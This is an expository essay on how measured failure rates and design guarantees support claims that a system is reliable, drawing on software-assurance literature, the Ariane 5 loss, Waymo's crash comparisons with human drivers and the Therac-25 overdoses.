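# Measured failure rates and design guarantees as grounds for claiming that a system is reliable

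## What it means to claim that a system is reliable

A system is reliable if it keeps doing what its users need. Engineers, regulators and courts can judge this from two kinds of evidence: a record of how often the system has failed, and design features that rule out some failures. The two kinds of evidence support different claims, although licence applications tend to use the word "reliable" for both.

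A nuclear reactor has software that shuts it down when the pressure rises too far. An engineer who has run the software through many simulated emergencies reports that it failed in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. A colleague who has studied the code reports that the software cannot leave the reactor running after a sensor has sent a reading above the limit.

The tester accepts that the software may fail and makes a statistical claim about how often it does, which he infers from counted failures. His count includes every kind of failure he would have noticed, even kinds nobody anticipated. His colleague offers a structural guarantee that a named failure cannot occur, given stated assumptions, because of how the system was built. Her claim covers only that failure and includes no failure rate. Either claim can be true while the other is false. The software might never ignore a high reading but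 still shut the reactor down without cause once a week. It might also have an excellent record but contain a path, not yet taken, on which it ignores the reading.

People who certify systems want both measured failure rates and design guarantees. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls a system "assured" when there are good reasons to believe that it will not show certain harmful behaviours, or will show them very rarely, for example no more than once in a million uses. Proving that a behaviour will not occur is quite different from proving that it will be very rare.

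### Faults, failures and specifications

An argument about reliability has to distinguish faults from failures, although the two words are near-synonyms in ordinary speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard vocabulary. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the cause, such as a wrong line of code or a cracked pipe. A fault can produce an error, which is a wrong value or condition inside the system that may or may not affect the service. A system can have many faults and no recorded failures, because a fault can lie dormant for years and many errors do no harm, as when a program overwrites a wrong number before using it.

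A system is usually judged correct if it meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do, but the specification itself can be wrong. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) gives a simplified account of an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in 1993. The designers wanted to stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air, so the software kept it off unless the wheels were turning. On the wet runway the aircraft aquaplaned, the wheels did not turn, the software kept reverse thrust off, and the aircraft overran the runway. The software had met its specification. Avižienis and colleagues would still count this as a failure, caused by a fault in the specification, because they judge a service by the function it should perform and not by the written description of that function. They accept that this lets people dispute whether a given event was a failure.

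A standard for judging reliability is even harder to find for a learned model, a component whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. The textbook chapter *Safety* points out that such models have no meaningful functional specification, and that it may be unclear what a correct output is. People can still count the pedestrians that a model misses if they agree on what a pedestrian looks like, but they usually cannot point to a defective line of code and correct it.

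Reliability also differs from safety. The same chapter uses the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a pressurized tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A tank with thinner walls and a relief valve can be safer. A falling failure rate therefore does not prove that harm is falling, unless each failure does about as much damage as before.

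### Wear, design faults and the conditions of use

Failure rates are easiest to picture for parts that wear out, such as bearings, which break at times that are partly a matter of chance. Software does not wear out, as Rushby (2009) observes in *Software Verification and System Assurance*. It fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, which are present in every copy from the first day. Replacing a worn bearing fixes the problem, but reinstalling a program brings back the same faults. Spares also help less with software, because two copies of a program given the same input fail together, while two identical pumps rarely wear out in the same hour. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. Hardware has design faults as well, and Avižienis and colleagues note that chip makers keep finding and listing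 them throughout a processor's life.

Engineers call failures of this kind systematic because the program fails every time exactly the same circumstances recur. A failure probability for software is still meaningful, because it describes how likely those circumstances are to arise. The program's response to a given input may be certain, but nobody knows in advance which inputs will trigger a fault or when they will arrive. Rushby adds that some faults are activated by almost any input, while others need a very unusual combination. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes discussions some thirty years earlier in which software experts argued that systematic failure made such a probability meaningless.

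A software failure rate describes both a program and how it is used. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) call the list of inputs a program meets, with their relative frequencies, its operational profile. Suppose a program miscalculates ages only for people born on 29 February. At a hospital it would fail on roughly one record in 1,461, while the same code would fail on every record at a club for people with leap-day birthdays.

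A structural guarantee depends on its trusted base, the parts and assumptions that must be right for the guarantee to hold. *Dependability Arguments with Trusted Bases* (Kang and Jackson, 2010) illustrates this with a program that copies a file from one computer to another. In a plain design, the copy is correct only if both file systems, both copying programs and the network all work correctly. In the alternative, the sending program also sends a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The receiving program writes the file to disk, reads it back, recomputes the hash and compares the two, so a copy corrupted by the network no longer goes unnoticed. This design has a smaller trusted base but a weaker guarantee. The plain design was supposed to deliver the file, while this one either delivers it or reports an error, and it may keep reporting errors forever if the network is bad enough.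 Kang and Jackson's formal analysis also showed that the guarantee depends on the sender's file system, which the informal argument had missed. If that system misreads the file before the hash is computed, the hashes will match even though the copy is wrong.

In many industries, whoever decides whether a system may go into service is given a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry takes its definition from the ministry's Defence Standard 00-56, which ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and adopts the same definition for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A safety case can include both counted failures and design arguments.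 *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists field data and formal methods among the kinds of evidence AI developers can use, but it warns that the older practice relied on clear system boundaries, stable architectures and known ways of failing, all of which modern AI systems lack.

### The statistical and the perfectionist position

Bertolino and Strigini (1998) found no explicit account in the software literature of how measured failure rates and design guarantees bear on each other, so they supplied one in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*. They describe two extreme positions. The "statistical" position is that a claim of reliability must come from running the software under realistic conditions, counting its failures and inferring a rate. The "perfectionist" position relies on convincing evidence that the software has no relevant defects,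 drawn from good development practice, inspections, systematic testing and formal proof (a machine-checked mathematical argument that a model of the system meets its specification).

Limited experience suggests that people who approve life-critical software see an extra round of checking as raising the chance that the program contains no dangerous defect, rather than as lowering an upper limit on its failure rate. Safety targets are usually stated as rates, so these people and those who think in terms of rates misunderstand each other.

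Bertolino and Strigini bring them together with three quantities:

- θ, the failure rate: the probability that the program fails on any one use.
- P, the probability of being fault-free: the probability that the program contains no fault that could cause the failure in question.
- Survival over T uses: the probability that the program gets through T uses without failing.

A safety assessor wants to know whether a system will survive, meaning that it will operate without failure. To find out, the statistical camp estimates the failure rate, θ, and the perfectionist camp tries to establish perfection, P. "Failure" can mean any failure or only a dangerous one, so the same mathematics applies to both reliability and safety.

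P, the probability that a program is perfect, can look odd because a finished program either has a fault or has none. Rushby interprets P either as the share of programs that would never fail, among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same problem, or as an assessor's degree of belief about the program at hand. He also requires more than agreement with a specification. A perfect program never fails however long it runs, so its requirements must have been right, which rules out the Warsaw software.

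The derivation takes a few lines. When development ends, the program is in one of two states. With probability P it is fault-free, and then it survives any number of uses. With probability 1 − P it is faulty, and then it survives only if none of the T uses happens to set off a fault. Write S for the chance of that. The two cases exclude each other and leave nothing out, so their probabilities add:

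survival = P × 1 + (1 − P) × S = P + (1 − P) × S

The second term cannot be negative, so survival ≥ P, whatever the value of T. Rearranging the equation as S + P × (1 − S) shows that survival ≥ S. Someone with no idea of P can therefore set it to zero without overestimating survival, as the statistical camp does.

If uses are independent and a faulty program fails with probability θ on each, the probability that it completes T uses without failing is S = (1 − θ)^T. Software failures cluster, so successive seconds of operation can't safely be treated as independent. Bertolino and Strigini therefore count an entire flight or plant emergency as one use.

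### What long service does to a failure rate

With P set to zero, they consider three systems. A reactor protection system that responds to two emergencies a year for 30 years is used 60 times. An airliner type with 400 aircraft, each flying 300 times a year for 30 years, makes 3.6 million flights. A car model that sells a million units, each driven on 300 trips a year for ten years, makes 3 billion trips. The table gives the probability that each system's critical software completes all of these uses without failure.

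| System | Uses (T) | θ = 10⁻⁹ | θ = 10⁻⁷ | θ = 10⁻⁵ | θ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system | 60 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.9994 | 0.94 |
| Airliner type | 3.6 million | 0.9964 | 0.698 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Car model | 3 billion | 0.05 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

At θ = 10⁻⁷, or one failure in ten million flights, the airliner's software would fail an average of 0.36 times over the life of the type, and the chance of no failure is 0.698. At θ = 10⁻⁹, the car's software would fail an average of three times, and the chance of no failure is only 0.05. The tester's figure from the opening, 1 in 10,000, is excellent for the reactor, giving it a chance of about 0.994 of no failure. The same rate would mean about 360 failures for the airliner and 300,000 for the car.

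If an assessor wants a 90% chance of no failure over the whole service life and relies on the failure rate alone, the reactor software must fail no more than about once in 570 uses, the airliner software no more than once in 34 million flights, and the car software no more than once in 28 billion trips. If the assessor relies on P instead, all three need a 90% probability that the software is fault-free. The difference matters in practice because American aviation rules require that catastrophic failures be "not anticipated to occur" during the whole life of an aircraft type. Bertolino and Strigini argue that if this means a probability below 10%, even a demonstrated failure rate of 10⁻⁷ is not low enough, while 90% confidence that the software has no dangerous faults would be sufficient.

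Arguments that a system has no faults become more useful the longer the system will be in service. Whether a program contains a fault is settled when development ends, but a faulty program can fail each time it is used, and over enough uses even a tiny chance of failure per use makes failure almost certain. The most important factor is how long the system will serve compared with how long people can observe it first. Testers can easily simulate sixty emergencies many times over, but they cannot easily do the same with 3 billion car trips.

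All of this depends on having a useful value for P, the probability that the program has no defects. Bertolino and Strigini think a value above 90% is plausible in two situations. In the first, the program is tiny, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs a single bit, and its builders have checked it with great effort. In the second, the claim covers only certain behaviours that a formal proof has excluded, such as two processes waiting for each other forever. For word processors and telephone exchanges, they put the probability of having no defects at practically zero.

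Even in the favourable situations they demand statistical evidence, for two reasons. The first is that P is itself a probability, and somebody has to justify its value. That would take statistics on how many of the company's similar programs turned out to have no faults, or on how often proofs of this kind, on problems of this kind, have missed something. Such statistics are possible in principle, but in 1998 nobody was collecting them, and *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* found much the same eleven years later. American road-safety authorities could relate fatal accidents to the design of cars, while the software industry had no comparable record of its failures. The perfectionist position is weak here because the inequality survival ≥ P, though beyond dispute, supports a claim of reliability only as well as the evidence supports P.

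The other reason is that P does not indicate how badly a faulty program would behave. If P is 0.99, there is still one chance in a hundred that the program is faulty. The first Space Shuttle software had a fault that caused a synchronisation error in more than one start-up in a hundred. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue that aircraft certifiers and the public also want protection in case the software does have faults, and that failure-free flight tests could give them confidence in that protection.

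### Four claims from one clean test run

When flight tests or other trials produce no failures, people are tempted to claim more than the results support. Suppose testers run the reactor software through 4,602 simulated emergencies, a number taken from a worked example by Bishop and colleagues, and record no failure. People commonly make four different claims based on such a result.

The most modest claim of reliability is that the testers saw no failure. This claim covers only past tests, and its value as evidence depends on whether the testers could recognise a failure. If the person or program judging each output can't detect some kinds of failure, those failures can occur and the claim will still be true.

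Software passes or fails a test under a rule that someone fixed beforehand, and that rule may be lenient. Musa and Ackerman describe an acceptance test for software that should fail no more than about once in ten hours of processor time. In their example, the software fails after 8 hours, again after 16, and a third time at hour 62, and it comfortably passes. A rule can also require the wrong behavior. The A320's software, for example, would have passed any test of whether reverse thrust stayed off while the wheels were not turning.

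To say that a system will rarely fail in use is to make a prediction. After 4,602 test runs without a failure, a standard calculation gives 99% confidence that the true failure rate, θ, is below 1 in 1,000. This limit is a confidence bound, meaning that θ is unlikely to exceed it given the test results. Bishop and colleagues require that outputs be judged perfectly and that the testers have drawn each case with the same probability as it has in real operation. If both conditions hold, the reactor has a 94% chance of getting through its 60 emergencies without a failure even if θ is at the limit, but the same limit would be useless to an airliner manufacturer.

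No number of clean runs can prove that failure is impossible unless the testers have tried every possible input, which is feasible only for very small components. They also cannot assume that the inputs between the ones they tried will work, because a single bit may separate an input that works from one that does not. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of errors but not their absence. Clean runs are still evidence against frequent failures. If an assessor gave the software an even chance of being fault-free and thought that any fault would show itself about once in 1,000 uses, then after 4,602 clean runs she should be about 99% sure that there is none. If she thought that a fault would show itself only once in a million uses, the same runs should barely move her from 50%. To claim that failure is impossible, she has to argue from the way the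 program is built, and she can then use the clean runs to check that the argument is not badly wrong.

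## The case for measured failure rates

People who assess the risk of a nuclear plant or an airliner put numbers on its pumps, valves and engines, and combine them into a figure for the whole. If the system also depends on software, they need a number for the software too, and a developer's report that skilled engineers wrote and reviewed the program doesn't supply one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, start from the premise that where people treat other risks numerically, software should also have to meet numerical reliability requirements, and someone should have to demonstrate that it does.

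In practice, software was often exempt from numerical reliability requirements. The most quoted requirement of the time allowed a civil airliner fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation, but it excluded software faults. Some customers did set figures. In one American air traffic control system, a key computer could be out of service for no more than three seconds a year. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could demonstrate the strictest of these figures, but they did not think this made the figures meaningless.

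The main appeal of counting failures is that the count includes failures from causes nobody thought of, even ones the tester cannot explain. The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket is the standard example of how much this can matter.

### The Ariane 5 guidance fault

On 4 June 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 30 to 40 seconds after lift-off. It was carrying four scientific satellites worth more than $500 million, according to the journalist Furniss. The fault lay in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The engineers had taken this system almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4.

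The unit's software converted several numbers into a format with a lower maximum, and a number above that maximum would shut the unit down. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the engineers had found seven variables that could cause this error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

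The reasoning that a variable related to horizontal velocity would stay within its limit held on Ariane 4 but failed on Ariane 5, which built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. When the variable passed its limit, the back-up inertial reference unit shut down. The active unit, which ran identical software, shut down 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The calculation that caused the shutdowns had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

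Nobody had tested the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory. Engineers could have put it on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals, and the Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault. After the accident, simulations with the real trajectory reproduced the whole sequence of events. Testers could have found the fault by running the unit under the expected flight conditions, even if they didn't know that the conversion existed.

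The Ariane 5 failure supports realistic testing more than trust in a good record. The inertial reference system had a clean record on Ariane 4, and the Inquiry Board criticised the project for assuming that this earlier use had validated it. The fault would also have been easy to find by testing, because it was certain to appear on Ariane 5's trajectory and one realistic run would have been enough. A fault that appears once in 10,000 runs takes far more testing to find.

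### What a clean run of tests supports

Suppose testers run a system n times, with cases drawn independently from its operational profile, and see no failure. At a failure rate of θ, the probability of this is (1 − θ)^n, just as it was for survival in service. A high θ would make a clean run unlikely. To find the confidence bound, the testers look for the value of θ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

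(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

When θ is small, ln(1 − θ) is almost exactly −θ, so

θ ≈ 3/n

After n test runs without a failure, 3/n is the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty campaigns of n runs would finish without a failure. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which gives the reactor software's bound of 1 in 1,000 after 4,602 failure-free runs.

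After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. That still allows 300 failures in a million uses, although the true number could be zero. Lowering the bound to 3 in 100,000 takes 100,000 tests without a failure.

A failure during testing weakens a statistical claim but doesn't refute it. One failure in 10,000 tests raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000, and two failures raise it to about 6.3. But a single counterexample is enough to refute a structural guarantee or one of its assumptions.

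Testers can measure a failure rate without looking inside the system, so the same calculation works for a relay, a short program or a learned model that nobody can interpret. However, their tests must match the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini report that getting representative test cases is hard but feasible, and that in some industrial projects later use confirmed the predictions made from tests.

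### Waymo's record against human drivers

A failure rate also lets people compare a new system with whatever it would replace. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. The most detailed public comparison of this kind now comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose data hub sets its crash rates beside those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the data covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

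| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The gap varies with the kind of crash. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. For front-to-rear crashes the figures were 169 and 88, a much smaller reduction. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include cases in which another driver hit its car from behind.

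Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that robotaxi companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For the human benchmark, its researchers use police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, including only passenger vehicles on surface streets.

The human crash rate is weighted by area, because crowded districts have more crashes and robotaxis spend more time there than human drivers do. If Waymo drove 80% of its miles in a district with 5 human crashes per million miles and 20% in one with 2, the benchmark would be 4.4 crashes per million miles, regardless of how human drivers split their miles between the two.

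The last step corrects for crashes not reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so police records would contain the other 68%, and the correction multiplies the recorded rate by about 1.47. Without it, the injury benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy an airbag.

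Both rates in the comparison are crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with someone has done as well as either of them, but it would look twice as bad if compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles.

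### How much three crashes can prove

Waymo reports that its cars had 94.82% fewer serious crashes than expected of human drivers, or 55 fewer. If human drivers would have had E serious crashes, then 0.9482 × E = 55, so E is about 58 and Waymo's cars had about 3. This count is derived from Waymo's figures, one of which is rounded, but it agrees with the results for individual cities, which imply one serious crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere.

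For crash rates, Waymo uses an exact Poisson interval, the standard method for counts of rare, independent events. For a count of 3 serious crashes, the lower limit is 0.6, the average at which 3 or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is 8.8, the average at which 3 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Dividing these limits by 271.3 million miles gives a rate between 0.002 and 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. Compared with the 58 expected crashes, the reduction is between 85% and 99%.

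That calculation treats the 58 as exact. Waymo uses a Clopper-Pearson binomial interval for its percentages, which also allows for chance in the human figures. This method pools the crashes of both groups and estimates Waymo's share. Human drivers in these cities cover billions of miles, so chance adds very little uncertainty to their figures, and the two methods should nearly agree.

Three crashes are therefore enough to establish a large difference overall, because even 8.8 is far below 58, but they are not enough to establish one in every city. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no serious crashes in 67.1 million miles, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but it drove only 8.6 million miles there. The upper bound is therefore about 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so the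 record does not yet show that Waymo has a lower rate of serious crashes in Atlanta.

With so few crashes, classification also matters. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and it marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Counting two or three unknown cases as serious could double the total, though the reduction would still be around 90%.

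### Independent checks and criticism

The intervals account for chance but not for bias in the comparison, which is the subject of most of the criticism. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024, with human driving in the same urban areas. They read the description of every robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the door. They used this method instead of correcting for unreported human crashes.

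Only 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes passed that test. The resulting rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes, Waymo's rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

That is almost the same reduction as Waymo's 82%, but the underlying rates are very different. Waymo's injury rate for human drivers is two and a half times the institute's, and its rate for its own cars is higher by roughly the same factor. The two teams covered different periods, drew their areas differently and treated minor crashes differently. These choices changed the ratio much less than they changed either rate, so the ratio is more trustworthy. The two teams' results agree less closely within a single city. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues' figures imply 76%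 fewer, and only 35% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds.

Even this study relied on Waymo for mileage and on the companies for crash descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort the same kind of descriptions and found that they often omit information. In 46% of the crashes where another field of the report named a police agency, the description did not mention the police and the model judged the crash not worth reporting. Counts based on the descriptions may therefore miss some robotaxi crashes. But Teoh and colleagues would have to have missed about two-thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes for the difference they found to disappear.

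*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), published in January, collects objections from several engineers and road-safety researchers. It quotes Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, who complained that Waymo controls what it releases and that outsiders lack the raw data. The Argument replied the same month with *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, which points out that anyone can download the crash list and mileage, and that outside reviewers have found occasional errors in the reports. It also concedes that the analysis would be more credible if it did not come from Waymo. The institute's study, published that July, partly met this objection.

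Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, with no occupants who could be injured. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles without passengers. In the crashes that Jang compared, across all robotaxi companies, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cases and 66% of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had people inside, someone was injured in 44% of crashes, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

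Waymo replies that its injury figures include pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The second point is stronger, because empty seats cannot explain the 82% and 95% reductions in the airbag figures. Empty cars surely account for part of the reduction in injuries, but it is hard to attribute Waymo's advantage mainly to them.

Liu also objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's benchmark partly accounts for this by excluding freeways and weighting by area, but it does not adjust for speed limit or time of day, because the human mileage data do not include them. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8% of human crashes. They could not tell how much of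 the difference comes from where the cars drive.

Koopman and Liu also question whether a record covering many software versions describes the current one. Koopman suggests that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo had recalled its software a month before Zipper's article because cars were driving past stopped school buses. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. Its figures also describe a service in which remote staff sometimes help the cars. Passengers and cities need to know about that whole service, but the figures do not measure how the software performs on its own.

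The sharpest dispute was about deaths. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, compared this with one death per 80 million miles for American drivers and concluded that Waymo was doing worse. This comparison makes the mistake about units described above, because the Waymo figure counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes and the human figure counts deaths. The Argument estimates that human-driven vehicles are involved in one fatal crash per 56 million miles, which makes Waymo look slightly better. Two crashes are too few for either comparison to mean much. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million, and Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

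### The choice of comparison

The average human driver is an easy standard to beat in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate below this average does not make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers or with taxi drivers, but says nobody publishes the mileage data it would need to do so.

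Impact NYC claimed in 2026 that Waymo has a higher rate of serious and fatal crashes than New York's existing for-hire cars. Miller (2026) quotes and rejects this claim. Based on Waymo's published figures, the claim could be true only if New York's for-hire drivers had fewer than about 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, one-twentieth of the rate for ordinary drivers in Waymo's cities.

Outsiders can argue about Waymo in this much detail only because it publishes its mileage. NHTSA requires robotaxi companies to report crashes but not miles, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors do not disclose their mileage voluntarily. Nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. The institute wants NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, and Waymo supports fuller reporting.

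Waymo bases its own claim of acceptable safety on an assessment made before release, not on the crash figures in the data hub. It decides whether a new version is "safe enough" using acceptance criteria and a safety case that covers the system's design, the methods of testing it and the results. The crash figures, which Waymo calls "retrospective validation" of how its cars have performed, are a later check on whether those decisions were sound. Waymo says the figures are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

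## The case for guarantees built into the design

Waymo can't use crash records to decide whether to release new software, because the record for that software only builds up after its release. Architects face a harder version of this problem, because each skyscraper is a new design and nobody can measure how often it fails. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, note that people trust a new tower because engineers have analysed how it will bear the forces they expect. Testing the tower would reveal little, because the tests would have to be gentle enough to leave it standing.

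Engineers can argue from a system's design before anyone is in danger, and the argument can cover inputs that nobody has tried. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, by the MIT computer scientist Daniel Jackson, cites an automatic test generator that was good at exposing bugs but exercised only 43% of one component's code blocks. An argument that the component never writes past the end of a list has to hold for the other 57% of the blocks as well.

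Some failures are also so serious that making them rare is not enough. Jackson expects a dependable system to deserve much more trust in some respects than in others. A single failure rate would not show these differences. For example, a radiotherapy machine may occasionally break down but must not overdose a patient, and an online shop may lose an item from a customer's basket but must never bill the wrong amount.

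No design argument is certain, as supporters of measured rates can point out, so even a "guaranteed" machine has some chance of overdosing a patient. But Bertolino and Strigini showed that the chance that the argument is wrong does not grow with the years in service.

### Direct evidence and small trusted bases

When Jackson wrote in 2009, certifiers mostly accepted indirect evidence, namely that a developer had followed approved practices and done some testing. He objected that nobody had shown that these practices produce dependable software. The US Food and Drug Administration had certified a radiotherapy machine whose badly engineered software led to fatal overdoses in Panama in 2001.

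Jackson wants developers to give direct evidence about the system they deliver. They should name its critical properties and argue that the software, the hardware and the operators together secure them. For a radiotherapy machine, the critical property is that the patient does not receive too much radiation, not that the code calculates the beam settings correctly. An outside certifier should be able to check the argument with far less effort than it took to build. The developer should also state every unproven assumption, so that it is clear who must ensure it holds.

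Developers rarely have the resources to make such an argument for a whole system. Somebody has to examine all the code that a critical property depends on. This code, called the trusted base, is small if the designers can make the property depend on one component, and faults in the rest of the code then don't endanger the property. Jackson's example of the opposite is the USS Yorktown, an American warship whose control and navigation network went down after an officer typed a zero into a database. The Navy blamed human error and trained its crew to work around bad entries, but Jackson blames the designers for letting one bad entry disable the network.

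### The parts of a structural guarantee

A structural guarantee relies on a mechanism placed at a point that every route to a specific failure must pass through. The mechanism blocks that failure as long as certain assumptions hold.

Some hospital pumps let patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes these pumps as safety-critical devices operated by a component that nobody can verify, the patient. A patient could press the button so often that she receives a dangerous dose. Because all the morphine has to pass the pump's motor, a designer could add a limiter that stops the motor once she has had the hourly maximum. She then can't receive more, however often she presses the button, even if she does so for reasons nobody foresaw.

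This guarantee assumes that the limiter measures time and volume correctly and that the nurse has loaded morphine of the expected strength. It also assumes that the pump is the only source of morphine, because a nurse can bypass the motor by injecting morphine with a syringe. It does not cover a pump that delivers no morphine.

### Removing the hazard or blocking it physically

Ways of blocking a failure differ in how much has to work correctly at the moment of danger. If designers remove the hazard, or the system's ability to cause it, nothing has to work at that moment. Jackson notes that Apple's OS X lets an administrator change the privileges only of users who are not logged in, so nobody can lose privileges in the middle of a task. The guidance fault on Ariane 5 would have done no harm if the engineers had switched off the calculation behind it at lift-off. Removal is often impossible,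 though, because the benefit depends on the hazard, as it does when a radiotherapy machine destroys a tumour by damaging tissue.

The next strongest kind of guarantee is a physical interlock, a device that prevents a dangerous action unless some condition holds. A microwave oven, for example, has a switch that cuts the power when the door opens. An interlock that does not depend on software works whatever the software commands, so its designer does not need to know which faults the software contains. In the 1980s, a series of radiotherapy accidents followed a manufacturer's decision to give up this protection.

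### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains why this was dangerous. To produce X-rays, the machine fired electrons at a target, using a beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment. A filter then spread and weakened the rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the target and filter were not in its path to protect the patient.

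The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent overdoses. For its successor, the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and left out some of the hardware protection. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from the eleven Therac-25s in use, and three of them died from the effects.

The best-documented accidents happened in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that she had meant "e" for electrons, and corrected it. She finished within about eight seconds, while the software was still setting the machine's magnets. One part of the program had already set the beam for X-rays and did not register the correction, while another part moved the turntable to the electron position. No part of the program checked that the beam setting matched the turntable position. The patient,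 who should have received 180 rads, probably received between 16,500 and 25,000. The display showed an underdose, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. Three weeks later the same thing happened to another patient.

The Therac-20's software contained the same error as the Therac-25's. At the University of Chicago, a physicist had noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings were triggering the error and that the machine's protective circuits were stopping the beam. The Therac-25 had no such circuits, and the same error killed patients.

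The interlocks had also hidden the fault. Because no Therac-20 patient had come to harm, nobody recognised the error until people had died on the later machine. Injury counts from the Therac-20 would have measured the safety of the software and the interlocks together, so they could not have shown how safe a machine would be with the same software and no interlocks. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself.

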